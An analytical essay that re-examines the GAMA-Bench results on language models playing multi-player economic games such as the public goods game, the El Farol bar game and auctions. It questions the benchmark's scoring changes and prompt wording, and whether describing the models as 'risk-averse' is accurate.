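| | Mostly ordered the cheap dish | Mostly ordered the costly dish |
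| --- | --- | --- |
| **Kept most tokens** | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen2 72B | Mixtral 8x22B |
| **Gave most tokens away** | GPT-3.5 Turbo (Nov 2023 and Jan 2024) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (Jun 2023), Llama 3.1 8B, Mixtral 8x7B |

Only Mixtral 8x22B made the selfish choice most of the time in both games, and only two versions of GPT-3.5 made the cooperative choice in both. The other ten models were selfish in one game and cooperative in the other. Seven of them spent little in both games, while the other three gave away most of their tokens and ordered the costly dish.

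This supports Huang and colleagues' remark about "spending less money" better than their warning about self-interest. The sorting is crude, since Llama 3.1 70B ordered the costly dish 48% of the time and so barely counts as preferring the cheaper one. Spending less is also not the same as avoiding risk, because neither game offers a choice between a safe option and one that might pay a selfish player more.

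Such behaviour also changed quickly across the three versions of GPT-3.5. The June 2023 version ordered the costly dish in about two-thirds of its turns, while the November 2023 version did so in fewer than 2%.

### GPT-4o doesn't fit the description

According to Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o tends to stay home in the bar game to avoid the risk of overcrowding. But it scored 70.0 in that game, the third-highest score on the leaderboard.

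GPT-4o's attendance missed the target of six players by an average of 1.8, compared with about 4.6 for GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4o's average miss also varied between runs, from 0.3 players in the best to 3.5 in the worst. An explanation based on a fixed preference for safety would have to account for this variation.

Llama 3.1 405B's results in the bar game varied even more. Its average score was 20.5, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 24.2. Since none of the five scores could fall below zero, at least one must have been above 40, so the model wasn't equally "conservative" in every run.

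Another test in the appendix makes the explanation harder to follow. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o replay the two social dilemmas after using a technique meant to bypass its value training. They report that it then took more risks, contributing less to the public pot and choosing the costly dish. Their scores imply the opposite on both counts:

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public goods score | 90.9 | 88.6 |
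| Tokens contributed, out of 20 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Diner's dilemma score, or percentage of costly dishes | 10.7 | 7.5 |

The changes are no larger than the usual variation between runs, so they are weak evidence of any effect. A bigger problem is that the main paper treats contributing little as a sign of risk aversion, while the appendix calls contributing less a "riskier" strategy. If the same choice can count as cautious or risky, the label "risk-averse" doesn't predict what a model will do.

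### Playing against someone who never changes

In two games, Huang and colleagues replaced one copy of GPT-3.5 with a player who follows a fixed rule, without telling the other nine copies. If the models ignored the other players, the replacement would make no difference to how they played.

In divide the dollar, the tenth player always bid 91. This left 9 golds for everyone else, so the copies could receive something only if they bid about one gold each. They did lower their bids, but they saw only the total of all bids, so they couldn't have known that one player was bidding for nearly everything. They may just have been reacting to a total that was too high and a payoff of zero, as they did in the ordinary game. Either way, their bids depended on what the other players had done.

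In the public goods game, the tenth player never contributed, and the copies could see this because the game shows each player's contribution. They still contributed more over time. Huang and colleagues suggest that they were making up for the shortfall, but GPT-3.5's contributions also rose in the ordinary game, so the increase might have happened anyway. The result does count against the idea that the copies were maximising their own payoffs, since they gave more to a pot that the tenth player shared without contributing.

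The researchers also gave GPT-4o different descriptions of its opponents in the guessing game. When they told it that the others were smart and would always choose 0, it chose 0 from the first round. When they said only that the others were smart, it started higher and reached 0 within a few rounds. GPT-4o therefore adjusted its choices to what it was told about the other players.

GPT-4o used this knowledge badly in the third case, where the other players were "stupid" and would choose at random. A good guess would then be around 33, but GPT-4o's own choices also looked random. It failed to optimise even though it had noticed the other players.

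### How human were the guesses?

Huang and colleagues also compared GPT-3.5's guesses with those of people. They took the human averages from Nagel's experiments, which used groups of 15 to 18 people and three different target fractions:

| Target | People's average | GPT-3.5's average | Equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 of the average | 27.05 | 34.59 | 0 |
| 2/3 of the average | 36.73 | 34.59 | 0 |
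| 4/3 of the average | 60.12 | 74.92 | 100 |

In a later study with 2,423 participants, the economist Ariel Rubinstein found a similar average of 36.2 for the two-thirds game. Huang and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5's behaviour is closer to that of humans than to the equilibrium, and this holds for all three fractions.

There are two reasons to discount the close match at two-thirds. First, the average of 34.59 corresponds to GPT-3.5's score of 65.4 for a whole run, so it appears to cover all 20 rounds, including those in which the copies had seen many earlier results. The copies chose about 50 before they had any feedback. Second, GPT-3.5's averages for one-half and two-thirds are identical to two decimal places, whereas people chose numbers almost 10 points lower when the fraction was one-half. Either changing the fraction did not affect the model's choices or one of the figures is a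 mistake.

The resemblance doesn't extend to the stronger models either. Gemini 1.5 Pro's choices, for example, averaged 4.6, much closer to the equilibrium than to the human average.

### Where "isolated optimisers" comes from

Huang and colleagues explain the leaderboard scores in terms of caution, not isolation. The phrase "isolated optimisers" has no clear source in the published research. It seems to be a later interpretation that combines their remarks on risk and self-interest with other studies' finding that models coordinate poorly.

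An early version of that finding comes from Akata and colleagues' *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), which studied two-player games with two options each. The models did relatively well on their own reward, "particularly when they do not have to explicitly coordinate with others". In coordination games, they responded poorly even to opponents with simple strategies. This behaviour is close to that of an isolated optimiser, but the study tested pairs of players, while GAMA-Bench uses groups of ten.

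Later summaries changed the claim about self-interest. In 2025, *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* repeated that models do well in games that reward self-interest. It described GAMA-Bench separately, without mentioning risk aversion. The 2026 textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, by some of the same researchers, instead called models surprisingly cooperative in such games, though still poor at coordination.

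The textbook's evidence that models cooperate comes largely from the prisoner's dilemma. In one experiment it describes, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 each played 100 rounds against opponents who betrayed them at different rates. All three cooperated at least as much as a typical person, although Llama 3 exploited any opponent who didn't always cooperate. GPT-4 was less forgiving in Akata and colleagues' experiments, where it stopped cooperating for good after a single betrayal.

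Its main example of poor coordination is Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two players want to attend the same concert but prefer different ones. People usually learn to take turns. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, even though it could predict the turn-taking when asked. Of all the behaviour in these studies, this comes closest to that of an isolated optimiser, but it didn't serve GPT-4's own interests well.

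A later chapter of the textbook comes closest to describing models as risk-averse, isolated optimisers. It concludes that interacting models could reason about self-interest but failed to coordinate well enough to benefit from it. Most of the evidence in both chapters, like GAMA-Bench's, comes from models released before 2025.

GAMA-Bench's results only partly agree with the textbook. Nine of the 13 models mostly ordered the cheap dish, which fits the description of them as surprisingly cooperative, but eight kept most of their tokens in the public goods game. The results on coordination are also mixed. Most of the newer models came close to a perfect total in divide the dollar, where ten copies can succeed by all making the same bid, but none did much better than tossing coins in the bar game, where some have to go and others have to stay home. In 2026, Sinishaw and colleagues similarly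 found that copies of a model coordinated best when they had to choose the same action.

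## How much of the verdict comes from the scoring rule and the stated goal?

When Huang and colleagues first published their results in March 2024, GPT-4 Turbo scored 10.8 in the public goods game and 99.1 in the diner's dilemma. They later changed which choices earn points, so the same choices by the same copies of the model now score 89.2 and 0.9.

### From rewarding cooperation to rewarding self-interest

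In the March version, Huang and colleagues expected models to "maximize social welfare beyond mere self-interests", so a model scored highest by contributing all 20 tokens in the public goods game and ordering the cheap dish in the diner's dilemma. On 25 April 2024, CUHK-ARISE changed the scoring of the three "betraying" games "to favor rational strategies (being self-interested)", according to its update log. In the public goods game and the diner's dilemma, the new score is 100 minus the old one. GPT-4 Turbo's variation between runs stayed at 1.8 points in one game and 0.7 in the other, as it would if the researchers had re-scored the old runs.

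The March auction score was for the version in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, so the best play was to bid the full valuation. The researchers then switched to the version in which winners pay their own bids, and awarded points for bidding below the valuation. They revised the auction formula again in November 2024. GPT-4 Turbo's auction score went from 85.6 to 8.7 and then to 24.2.

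Together, these changes lowered GPT-4 Turbo's overall score from 72.5 to 62.4. The reversal in the public goods game raised it by 9.8 points and the one in the diner's dilemma lowered it by 12.3, for a net loss of about 2.5 points. The auction accounts for the other 7.7.

Some of the paper's conclusions changed along with the scores. In March, the three versions of GPT-3.5 scored 56.4, 69.2 and 68.2, in order of release, and the abstract described "marked advancements" with each update, although the third version scored slightly lower than the second. Nearly two-thirds of the rise from the first version to the second came from the diner's dilemma, where copies of the second version ordered the cheap dish far more often. The same three models now score 42.7, 45.1 and 44.4, and a revised abstract described them as having "similar intelligence".

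Huang and colleagues also reversed their judgement of chain-of-thought prompting (asking a model to reason in writing before it answers). The prompting made GPT-3.5 more self-interested in both social dilemmas. In the March paper, they treated this as an unwanted side effect that undermined social welfare, and concluded that the best way to improve the model was to tell it that it was a cooperative assistant. In a later version, they counted the same effect as progress because the model had recognised free-riding as the optimal strategy, and they judged chain-of-thought prompting the best method.

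The GAMA-Bench paper also changed its explanation of GPT-4 Turbo's play. It first attributed the model's small contributions to the public pot to "a preference for individual gain over collective benefit". After the scoring changed, it used this phrase to explain the model's low score in the diner's dilemma instead. But GPT-4 Turbo's copies had almost always made the cooperative choice in that game, so the phrase described the opposite of what they did.

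The current paper attributes both results to caution. Only the explanation for the bar game, a "conservative" preference for staying home, has stayed the same. The paper therefore added its broader description of GPT-4 as risk-averse after the scores had changed, without any new play by GPT-4 in the two social dilemmas to support it.

### The ranking if cooperation earned points

Subtracting each score from 100 undoes the April change for the two social dilemmas. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score in the public goods game goes from 100.0 to 0, and its score in the diner's dilemma goes from 35.9 to 64.1. The total of its eight scores falls from 558.4 to 486.6, so its overall score, which is their average, falls from 69.8 to 60.8.

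GPT-4o's total barely moves. Its 90.9 becomes 9.1 and its 10.7 becomes 89.3, which reduces the total from 533.6 to 530.4 and the overall score from 66.7 to 66.3. That is enough for first place:

| Model | Current score | Current rank | Score with both games reversed | New rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 66.7 | 2 | 66.3 | 1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 62.4 | 4= | 64.9 | 2 |
| Qwen2 72B | 56.7 | 7 | 61.4 | 3 |
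| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.0 | 8 | 61.3 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69.8 | 1 | 60.8 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (Jan 2024) | 44.4 | 11 | 59.0 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 61.8 | 6 | 58.9 | 7= |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (Nov 2023) | 45.1 | 10 | 58.9 | 7= |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9 | 3 | 56.2 | 9 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 45.7 | 9 | 52.8 | 10 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (Jun 2023) | 42.7 | 13 | 46.5 | 11= |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 62.4 | 4= | 46.5 | 11= |
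| Mixtral 8x7B | 43.4 | 12 | 42.4 | 13 |

The three best models according to the paper's abstract all drop several places. Mixtral 8x22B drops furthest, from joint fourth to joint eleventh, because it was the only model that mostly made the selfish choice in both games. The January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, which mostly made the cooperative choice in both, gains 14.6 points.

The new ranking is no more precise than the old one. Only 2.5 points separate third place from eighth, while GPT-4o's overall score varied by 12 points between runs. GPT-4o comes first or second under either rule, but this is largely because its scores in the two social dilemmas add up to about 100, so reversing both scores hardly changes its total.

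### Why score self-interest?

The March rule had a serious flaw. In the public goods game, GPT-4 Turbo's copies lost points for maximising their own tokens, which was the goal stated in the prompt. The prompts' goals were the same in March as they are now, so the April change brought the score for this game into line with its stated goal.

Huang's slides give a different reason, that scoring social welfare would "require priors", or assumptions made in advance. The slides don't list these assumptions, but the auction shows why a welfare score would need some. If only the ten bidders count, the best result is for everyone to bid nothing and the winner to get the item for free. If the seller counts as well, the price doesn't affect the total, because the seller receives what the winner pays. The best result is then for the item to go to the player who values it most.

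Scoring self-interest requires fewer assumptions in the public goods game and the diner's dilemma. Each has a dominant choice, so a self-interested player doesn't have to predict what anyone else will do. But in the bar game and divide the dollar, the best choice depends on the other players, and many outcomes are Nash equilibria, so scoring self-interest also requires assuming which equilibrium the players ought to reach.

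### The bar game's reference strategy earns very little

The bar game has 210 equilibria without randomising in which six players go and four stay home, one for each way of choosing the six. All are unequal, since the players at the bar earn twice as much as those at home. Huang overlooks these equilibria in the slides, which also state that the game has none without randomising, because if everyone acts the same way, the bar is either full or empty.

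The benchmark's reference strategy, in which each player goes with a probability of 60%, isn't quite an equilibrium. A player who goes earns 10 points if at most five of the other nine do. If the others go with a probability of 60%, the chance of that is about 51.7%, so going earns 5.17 points on average, while staying home earns 5. Each player would do slightly better by always going. The equilibrium in which all ten players go with the same probability is at about 60.7%, where both options have the same average score.

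Players in that equilibrium average 5 points each, exactly what they would earn by staying home every night. The points they gain when the bar has room are cancelled out by the nights when it is overcrowded. The average results for different ways of choosing are:

| How the ten players choose | Points earned by all ten together | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone stays home | 50 | 0 |
| Each goes with a probability of 40% | 66 | 64 |
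| Each tosses a fair coin | 62 | 75 |
| Each goes with a probability of 60% | 51 | 80 |
| Exactly six go every time | 80 | 100 |

The reference players score only 80 because they choose independently, so exactly six players, the right number, turn up in only about a quarter of rounds. Players who decide by coin toss score slightly lower, about level with the best models, but together earn about 11 more points per round.

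Missing the target by one player changes the score equally in either direction, but the effect on the group's total payoff depends heavily on the direction. One empty place at the bar lowers the total by 5 points, while a seventh visitor lowers it by 65.

This makes GPT-4 Turbo's supposedly conservative play look less bad. Attendance differed from six by an average of 4.6 players. If the bar was never overcrowded, the group lost about 23 points per round to empty places and earned 57, more than players following the reference strategy would earn. Even if all ten copies had gone to the bar in one of the 20 rounds, the group's average would have been about 54.

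The copies did miss opportunities, because any one of them could have doubled its payoff by going to a nearly empty bar. But the group earned at least roughly as many points as one following the strategy that the benchmark recommends, even though its benchmark score was only 23 out of 100.

A score well above 80, however, suggests that players aren't just randomising independently. GPT-4o scored 95.0 in one of its five runs. Ten players who each went with a probability of 60% would almost never score that high over 20 rounds, because their scores would usually fall within about 4 points of 80.

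### Trillions of ways to divide 100 golds

Divide the dollar has even more equilibria. Any bids that add up to exactly 100 are a Nash equilibrium, though Huang and colleagues give only the equal split. Ten players bidding whole numbers can divide 100 golds in more than four trillion ways.

The scoring formula gives all these divisions a perfect score, but it also gives high scores to some equilibria that are bad for everyone. If each player bids 12, the bids total 120 and nobody receives anything. No player can fix this alone, because the other nine bids already total 108. This outcome scores 80, the same as if each player had bid 8 and received it.

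An imperfect score in this game therefore doesn't show whether anyone got paid. GPT-4 Turbo's 98.1 could come from careful players who stayed just under 100 or from slightly greedy ones who went just over.

### What the prompts ask the players to want

The goal stated in a prompt and the choice that scores best don't always fit together. In the six simultaneous games they are:

| Game | Goal in the prompt | Play that scores best |
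| --- | --- | --- |
| Guess 2/3 of the average | Choose the number closest to two-thirds of the average | Everyone chooses 0 |
| El Farol bar | "maximize your fun" | Six players go |
| Divide the dollar | Maximise individual gain without taking the total over 100 | Bids add up to 100 |
| Public goods game | "maximize your total token count by the end of the game" | Contribute nothing |
| Diner's dilemma | "maximize your overall satisfaction", balancing the dish's quality and "the cost shared" | Order the costly dish |
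| Sealed-bid auction | "maximize your total utility" | Bid as low as possible |

The stated goal matches selfish play most closely in the public goods game, where keeping every token is the most reliable way to end up with the most. Gemini 1.5 Pro's copies contributed nothing in any of their five runs. A selfish player would do this, but so would one that was just following the instructions. Similarly, capturing pieces in chess isn't a sign of greed, because the purpose of the game is to win.

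The goal leaves one possible reason to contribute. It refers to the total after 20 rounds, so a player might give tokens early in the hope that others will follow. Contributing 20 tokens leaves the giver 16 tokens worse off, and the giver gets back 0.2 tokens for each token another player contributes. To break even, the giver would need the other nine players to respond by contributing 80 more tokens in total, or almost 9 each. A model that expects this much response could contribute while still trying to maximise its own total.

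In the diner's dilemma, the goal is ambiguous because "the cost shared" could mean the player's share of the bill or the whole bill. The costly dish gives 5 more points of enjoyment but adds 1 to the player's share and 10 to the whole bill, so it is the better choice only under the first reading. The scoring rule gives points for only one of the two dishes.

Other parts of the prompt may steer players towards the cheap dish. One rule states that the costly dish isn't tasty enough to justify its price for someone dining alone. After each round, players see the total bill, their own payment and their own utility, but not what they would have earned with the other dish. If all ten start with the cheap dish, they see the same satisfactory result every time and have no direct evidence that switching would increase their utility.

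These goals could explain why seven of the 13 models kept most of their tokens but also ordered the cheap dish. A model could have followed one instruction to maximise its own tokens and another to consider the shared cost, without being thrifty or risk-averse in general. If the cheap dish counts as the right answer in the diner's dilemma and the public goods game keeps its current scoring rule, GPT-4o again comes first with 76.5, followed by GPT-4 Turbo with 74.7 and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 73.3.

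This explanation doesn't cover every model. Llama 3.1 8B, Mixtral 8x7B and the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 all gave away most of their tokens, despite being told to maximise them, and mostly ordered the costly dish. Obedience, selfishness and thrift can't easily explain this behaviour. The models may have misunderstood one or both games.

### Caution in the instructions

Two of the other prompts encourage behaviour that can look like a model's own caution. In the bar game, players are told to go if they predict that fewer than 60% will go, and to stay home otherwise. But under the rules in the same prompt, the bar is still enjoyable when exactly 60% go. A player who expects six people at the bar, including itself, would earn 10 points by going, but would stay home if it followed the instruction literally.

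The instruction is also awkward for ten copies of one model. If they all make the same prediction and follow the same rule, they all go or all stay home. They can then stay home because they predict a busy bar and follow the prompt's advice.

In divide the dollar, the goal stated in the prompt is for players to maximise their gain "without causing the total sum of bids to exceed" 100. A player with no fear of ending up with nothing could therefore bid 9 instead of 10 to follow this instruction.

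Players in the auction are told to answer with a whole number between 0 and their valuation, so a player who follows this format can't bid more than the item is worth to them. This matters most in the unscored version, where Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 tended to bid too little. With overbidding ruled out, any mistakes or random variation could only push the average bid below the valuations. In the scored version, some underbidding makes sense even for a player who is indifferent to risk.

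### Disposition or obedience?

A model has a disposition to free-ride if it would do so without anyone telling it to pursue its own payoff. GAMA-Bench can't show that a model has this disposition, because every public goods prompt includes an instruction to maximise the model's own tokens. Huang and colleagues' warning about self-interested behaviour accurately describes some of the play, but much of that behaviour was what the prompts instructed the models to do.

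The results still help predict what models do under similar instructions. A company might tell a purchasing agent to get the lowest price, or a trading agent to maximise profit. A model that keeps 90% of its tokens when told to maximise them might pursue those goals just as single-mindedly, whether or not it would pursue them without being told to.

High contributions are more informative about a model than low ones because they go against the instruction. A model that understands the game and still gives away most of its tokens might care enough about the group to override its stated goal, or might expect the others to repay it. But the model would first have to show that it understands the game. GPT-3.5 failed one test of this, because its copies still contributed similar amounts when the pot was multiplied by zero.

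To tell whether models free-ride by disposition or because they are following the stated goal, an experiment would have to keep the payoffs fixed and change the goal. One group of players could receive the current instruction, another an instruction to maximise the group's total, and a third only the rules. If free-riding disappeared in the third group, the instruction would be the likely cause, but if it continued there, obedience to a stated goal couldn't be the reason. Huang and colleagues tried four rewordings of each prompt, but the ones they print, for the guessing game, all keep the original goal.

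## Is the cautious play risk aversion in the economist's sense?

Huang and colleagues' risk-averse label also makes predictions that have nothing to do with the scoring rule or the wording of the goals. To an economist, a risk-averse player has a curved utility function, and the same curve guides the player from one game to the next. Economic theory gives the direction in which that curve should push a self-interested player in each of the six simultaneous games:

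| Game | A risk-averse player, compared with a risk-neutral one | GPT-4 Turbo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guess 2/3 of the average | No difference | Chose 8.4 on average |
| Public goods game | No difference: both keep everything | Kept 89% of its tokens |
| Diner's dilemma | No difference: both order the costly dish | Ordered the cheap dish 99% of the time |
| El Farol bar | Goes less often | Went about 14% of the time |
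| Sealed-bid auction | Bids more | Bid less |
| Divide the dollar | Leaves a margin below 100 | Missed 100 by 1.9 golds on average |

Only the bar game clearly goes the way the label suggests, and even there the effect is far too large for ordinary risk aversion.

### Games in which attitude to risk makes no difference

Huang and colleagues write that GPT-4 "does not take the risk to invest" in the public pot. But a player loses 0.8 tokens for each token contributed, whatever the others do, so a player need not be risk-averse to refuse. The only gamble is to give early in the hope that the others will follow, and they would have to respond so generously to make up for the loss that a risk-neutral player might well not try it either.

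Risk aversion explains the choice of the cheap dish in the diner's dilemma less well, because that choice gives up 4 units for certain. A player whose utility rises with their own surplus would never prefer it, whatever their attitude to risk. A diner who looked only at the worst case would also order the costly dish, because its surplus can't fall below 0, while the cheap dish's can fall to −4.

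Loss aversion, which means giving losses more weight than equal gains, doesn't easily explain choosing the cheap dish either. The costly dish adds 5 units of enjoyment and 1 unit to the diner's share of the bill, so a diner would prefer the cheap dish only if each unit paid mattered to them more than five times as much as each unit enjoyed.

In the guessing game a player either wins or loses, so every player who prefers winning should choose the number most likely to win, whatever their attitude to risk.

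### A sure 5 points or a gamble on 10

The bar game does offer a choice between safety and risk. Staying home pays 5 points for certain, and going pays 10 if the bar has room and 0 if it doesn't. A risk-neutral player goes when the chance of finding room is above 50%. A player with the square-root utility function values going at √10 times that chance and staying home at √5, so they go only when the chance is above about 71%.

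When all ten players go with the same probability, the equilibrium probability is about 61% for risk-neutral players. For players with square-root utility it is about 52%, which gives each player who goes a 71% chance of finding room. This risk aversion has no effect on the equilibria in which six particular players always go and the other four never do, because nobody in those faces any uncertainty.

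GPT-4 Turbo's score of 23.0 implies an attendance of about 14%, if the bar was never overcrowded. The same score could also come from ten copies that all went to the bar together on some nights, but Huang and colleagues say the model favoured staying home. Risk-averse players in the 52% equilibrium would score about 77, slightly more than any of the 13 models on the leaderboard, so moderate risk aversion can't explain a low score in this game.

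Economists often measure risk aversion by the number γ (gamma) in the utility function *x*^(1 − γ), where *x* is the payoff. A γ of 0 means risk neutrality, and a γ of 0.5 makes utility the square root of the payoff. When γ is 1 or above, the function takes a different form, and the player refuses any gamble that might pay zero. If nine other players each have a 14% chance of going to the bar, a tenth who goes will find it overcrowded about once in 2,500 nights. A player who understood this and was still indifferent between a 99.96% chance of 10 points from going and a sure 5 from not going would have a γ of about 0.999.

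Even the square-root prediction assumes that the player starts each night with no points. After ten nights at home, a player already has 50. If we apply the square root to the running total, the player needs only a 51% chance of room to go out, which is barely different from risk neutrality.

### Staying home without finding out

A wrong belief about the crowd is a simpler explanation. *El Farol* is based on a model by the economist W. Brian Arthur, in which people forecast attendance from past weeks. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) explains that low attendance leads more of these forecasts to favor going, so people come back. In the version that GAMA-Bench scores, players who stay home learn only that they earned 5 points, so they can't see that attendance was low and correct their forecasts.

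Suppose all ten copies go to the bar on the first night and earn nothing. Each concludes that the bar is too busy and stays home on the second night. The bar is then empty, but none of them finds out, so each can go on believing it is full for the remaining 18 rounds. A risk-neutral player with this belief behaves just like an extremely risk-averse one. The GPT-3.5 results give some support to this explanation, since its copies went less often when those at home couldn't see the attendance. Huang and colleagues don't report the same comparison for GPT-4 Turbo.

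Theoretical work on learning also suggests that players can stay away from the bar without disliking risk. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) cites a result by the economist Duncan Whitehead that players who learn by reinforcement, repeating whatever has paid off, sort themselves into some who always go and some who never do.

A wrong belief doesn't fully explain the cautious play, because a player could test the belief at little risk. One wasted visit loses 5 points, while discovering that the bar stays uncrowded gains 5 points in every remaining round. With 19 rounds left, a visit is worthwhile on average if the chance of such a discovery is at least 5%. A player that never visits is short-sighted, very cautious, or following the prompt's advice to stay home unless it expects the bar to be quiet.

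Some of the choices in this game are also errors. When Huang and colleagues set the bar's capacity to zero, going always earned 0 and staying home always earned 5, yet Llama 3.1 70B's copies went 27% of the time. At a capacity of 100%, where going always earned 10, they stayed home 28% of the time. The prompt may have caused some of the second error, since it recommends going only when fewer than 100% will go, but it can't explain the first. If a model picks the lower of two certain payoffs about as often by going as by staying home, its attendance in the ordinary game is poor evidence of its attitude to risk.

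### In the auction, the low bid is the gamble

In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid and the losers pay nothing. A bidder who bids below their valuation therefore gains if they win and loses no money if they don't. Their risk is missing the item, and a higher bid reduces that risk, although a low bid may sound more cautious because it commits less money.

In the ten-bidder equilibrium, risk-neutral players bid 90% of their valuations. Risk aversion changes what the bidder maximises from (*v* − *b*) × *b*⁹ to (*v* − *b*)^(1 − γ) × *b*⁹, where *v* is the valuation and *b* the bid. The best bid is then

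*b* = 9*v*/(10 − γ).

A bidder with square-root utility bids about 95% of the valuation, and the bid approaches 100% as γ approaches 1. GPT-4 Turbo bid about 76% on average, which fits a γ of about −1.9 and so implies a risk-loving player. Such a player would turn down a sure 31 tokens for a coin toss that pays 40 or nothing. Risk preferences could therefore explain the model's play in both games only if it were extremely risk-averse in the bar game and strongly risk-seeking in the auction.

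Suppose a bidder values the item at 150 and the nine rivals each bid 76% of their own valuations, which lie between 0 and 200:

| Bid | Gain from winning | Chance of winning | Average gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 114 (76% of 150) | 36 | 7.5% | 2.7 |
| 135 (90% of 150) | 15 | 34% | 5.2 |

The bid of 114 offers a small chance of a large gain but earns less on average than a bid of 135, so neither a risk-neutral nor a risk-averse bidder in this position should choose it.

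GAMA-Bench's players couldn't have worked out the 90% equilibrium bid from the rules, because the prompt doesn't give the range of possible valuations. A player who expected weak competition might reasonably bid 76%, which is close to the 75% equilibrium for four bidders instead of ten.

But the risk-averse explanation still fails when bidders are missing information. Pease and Whitmeyer (2026), in *On Risk Aversion in Auctions*, call one bid safer than another if anyone who prefers the first would still prefer it after becoming more risk-averse. They prove that when bidders know their own valuation and what they get if they lose, the higher of two sensible bids is always safer, whatever they believe about their rivals. In the example above, bidding 135 yields a gain of 15 or 0, a narrower range than the 36 or 0 from bidding 114. *Going... going... wrong* (2021) also notes that risk aversion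 never lowers a bidder's best bid in a first-price auction when the rivals' strategies stay the same, and that it raises equilibrium bids.

Pease and Whitmeyer find the opposite effect in some other auctions. If the winner pays the second-highest bid and bidders don't know exactly what the item is worth, winning is risky, so more risk-averse players bid less. GAMA-Bench's bidders do know their valuations, so in its unscored second-price version, bidding the full valuation is best whatever a player's attitude to risk. Risk aversion therefore can't explain GPT-3.5's low bids there either.

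People tend to err towards risk aversion. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, review laboratory experiments in which people bid above the risk-neutral equilibrium in first-price auctions. They also tested five language models. GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before each decision, bid almost exactly at the equilibrium when bidders had private valuations. But they had prompted every bidder to maximise expected profit, which amounts to an instruction to be risk-neutral.

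Ten of GAMA-Bench's 13 models bid below 90% of their valuations on average. They include Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o, which Huang and colleagues also describe as cautious. Qwen2 72B comes closest to consistent risk aversion. It bid 97.5% of its valuations and got the lowest bar score on the leaderboard. But it ordered the cheap dish every time, which no degree of risk aversion explains.

### A simpler rule: spend as little as possible

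GPT-4 Turbo kept its tokens, ordered the cheap dish, bid low and stayed home. A rule of spending as little as possible would produce the first three choices, and the fourth if going out counts as spending. Huang and colleagues report that GPT-4o ordered the cheaper dish to reduce its spending, which also fits the rule. The rule doesn't apply to the divide-the-dollar game, where a bid is a claim on the pot and costs nothing.

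If models in general follow such a rule, those that were thrifty in the two social dilemmas should also bid low and stay home. The average scores of the seven models that were thrifty in both differ from those of the other six in the expected direction:

| | Auction (higher means lower bids) | Bar (lower means further from the target of six players) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The seven thrifty models | 19.5 | 37.3 |
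| The other six | 14.1 | 64.9 |

There are clear exceptions. Qwen2 72B was thrifty in both dilemmas but bid almost its full valuation. Llama 3.1 8B gave away most of its tokens and ordered the costly dish, but bid lower than any other model. GPT-4o was also thrifty, but had one of the best scores in the bar game.

The rule was also drawn from the results it explains, which gives it an advantage in fitting them. Several of the 13 models are versions of one another, so they don't provide 13 independent tests. The rule still describes GPT-4 Turbo's play better than risk aversion does. A new game could distinguish the two explanations by making safety expensive, for example by selling insurance against a likely loss. A risk-averse player would buy it at a fair price, but a player who only wanted to keep spending low would not.

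### Paying to avoid a disaster

There is evidence of risk aversion in other models. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared two models' answers to a survey about risky choices with people's answers. Both models were more risk-averse than the people, although OpenAI's o1-mini came closer to them. The study aimed to reproduce human answers, so its results partly measure how cautious the models predicted people would be.

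*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models in a game where safety does cost something. Six players start with 40 units each. In every one of ten rounds, each player privately pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool, then sees what everyone paid. They can't exchange messages. If the pool reaches 120 by the end, the players keep whatever they haven't paid. If it falls short, then with probability *p* they all lose everything they have left.

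An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round. If everyone pays it, each player keeps 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each keeps 40 with a probability of 1 − *p*, or 40 × (1 − *p*) on average. A risk-neutral group therefore does better by paying when *p* is above 50% and by keeping everything when *p* is below 50%. Nobody paying is a Nash equilibrium whenever *p* is below 100%, because one player can't reach the target alone. Reaching exactly 120 can be an equilibrium only when *p* is at least 50%.

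The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and xAI's Grok 4.20, the last two in versions that don't reason at length before answering. They chose models of the kind that companies might deploy in large numbers. In the main experiment, six copies of one model played ten games at each of 11 risk levels. The average payments per player, out of 40 units, included:

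| Risk (*p*) | Best for a risk-neutral group | Claude | Gemini | GPT | Qwen | Grok |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 20.9 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 18.0 | 37.4 |
| 10% | 0 | 20.6 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 18.4 | 31.9 |
| 30% | 0 | 21.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 18.4 | 33.3 |
| 50% | 0 or 20 | 21.1 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 18.6 | 33.6 |
| 70% | 20 | 20.6 | 20.0 | 19.7 | 18.5 | 34.2 |
| 90% | 20 | 21.2 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 18.4 | 38.2 |
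| 100% | 20 | 21.2 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 18.0 | 39.9 |

Four of the five models paid roughly an equal share at every positive risk level. People respond to the risk much more. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, half of the human groups reached the target at a risk of 90%, and none did at 10%.

Very strong risk aversion could produce such flat payments. Huynh and colleagues calculate that a player prefers a certain 20 units to a 1 − *p* chance of 40 if γ is at least

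1 − log₂(1/(1 − *p*)).

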